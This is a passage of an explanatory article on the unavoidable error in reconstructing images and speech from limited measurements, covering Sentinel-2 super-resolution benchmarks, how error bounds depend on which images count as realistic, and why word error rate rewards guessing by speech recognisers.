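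The automatic search, which had failed for brains, worked here because the group cut the images into small patches. Each patch covers 40 by 40 metres and depends only on nearby pixels. The 179 images gave over 160,000 patches, enough to find many that looked the same at 10-metre resolution but different at 2.5. For some patches of forest, the search found matching patches of farmland. The group concedes that a field inside a forest is unlikely, but the coarse patch alone does not rule it out. The surrounding landscape would often help tell the two apart, so the search probably exaggerates the uncertainty of a whole image.

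The diffusion model's errors were often close to the minimum, which is half the diameter of the feasible set. This suggests that its outputs were near the middle of the set and therefore not very sharp. *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) gives a lower limit on the average error, instead of the worst-case error, for each type of land. Several sharpening methods had errors of about the same size, all above this limit, so much of the remaining error seems to come from the satellite rather than the method.

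Adding measurements should reduce invention, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Beyond Pretty Pictures* (2025), HighResNet, which combined several Sentinel-2 images of the same place, had the lowest hallucination score, and Swin2SR, which used a single image, had the highest. But HighResNet's images were less useful for mapping types of land, so inventing less doesn't necessarily make a method better for the task.

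These scores come from OpenSR-test, a collection of Sentinel-2 images paired with sharper ones from other sources. *DiffFuSR* (2025) explains that the test counts false, missed and correctly added details separately, and also checks whether the sharpened image still matches the original when shrunk again. The separate counts matter because methods that add nothing score well on the shrinking check. In *InfScene-SR* (2026), plain interpolation matched the original at 42.0 decibels and the paper's own method at 20.4. A final step that forces agreement raised the match to 45.1, but some misplaced texture remained.

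*InfScene-SR* also tests whether software trained on real sharp images can outline land features in the sharpened ones. The software scored 0.755 out of 1 for overlap with the correct outlines, against 0.758 on the real sharp images and 0.725 on interpolated ones. This is good evidence that the method preserves the features the software outlines, but a single invented building would hardly affect the score.

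Researchers are now attempting larger increases in resolution. *From Sentinel-2 to 1-m Imagery* (October 2026) compares methods that sharpen 10-metre images to 1 metre, so each pixel becomes 100. The methods receive one natural-colour image and none of the other bands or repeat images that Sentinel-2 provides. This isolates how well each method reconstructs detail, but leaves out measurements that could reduce the guesswork. The input is a median of images from 2022, so it can't show where a lorry stood on the day another satellite took the sharp reference image.

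### Which images count as realistic

All of these bounds depend on which images count as realistic. If (9, 1) is the only realistic image, a reading of 10 has one possible explanation and the unavoidable error is zero. If every pair of positive numbers that sums to 10 is realistic, the error is about 7. Nobody can list every realistic image of a brain or landscape, so a computed bound depends on the collection of images used as well as the forward model.

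A collection that lacks rare diseases therefore gives a reassuring result for the patients a radiologist worries about. The same gap makes a learned prior unreliable, but adding a single image of the disease to the collection can reveal the problem at once, whereas a network trained on thousands of healthy scans may hardly change after training on one more. An expert can also paste in a detail to supply a rare case by hand, and the group sees this control as an advantage over drawing random samples.

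The pasting test needs a forward model that is known and linear, meaning that the data from the sum of two images equal the sum of the data from each. MRI and the shrinking of a picture are approximately linear. But for Sentinel-2, the group used a standard shrinking formula to approximate what the satellite does. If the real sensor blurs the ground slightly differently, some details that the test classes as invisible may be faintly visible, or the reverse.

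### How far the proofs reach into speech

The basic bound can extend to speech because Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues allow almost any forward model and almost any measure of distance. Noise need not be added to the signal, so it can include a speaker's accent or the echo of a room. A natural distance between two sentences is the number of words that must be changed, added or removed to turn one into the other, which is the count used in word error rate.

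Suppose a lorry drowns out part of a sentence, and two sentences that differ in four words both fit the recording. Any transcript's errors against the two sentences add up to at least four, so it has at least two errors against one of them. A recogniser can avoid inventing anything by leaving a gap, the equivalent of a blurred image, but word error rate penalises this. If the two sentences are equally likely, a guess has no errors half the time and four the other half, averaging two, while a gap always counts as four missing words. Developers who choose between recognisers by word error rate therefore reward guessing.

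The stronger results of Iagaru and colleagues don't carry over directly to speech, since they assume that noise adds to the data and that one can add a detail to a signal. Their tests also fail for practical reasons. It isn't possible to insert a word into the null space of a microphone. The search for two matching examples would have to compare recordings, and the waveforms of one sentence spoken by two people usually differ much more than those of two sentences spoken by one person. A speech synthesiser can produce one recording of a sentence, but the feasible set has to account for every voice and room.

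Invented sentences are avoidable under the bound when nobody is speaking. A clear recording of an empty room fits only one transcript, the empty one, so the feasible set has a diameter of zero and a perfect recogniser would make no error. When Whisper writes "thanks for watching" over such a recording, the model is at fault, since no information is missing. An ordinary voice detector can therefore prevent many of these inventions, but no software can recover the words that the lorry drowned out.
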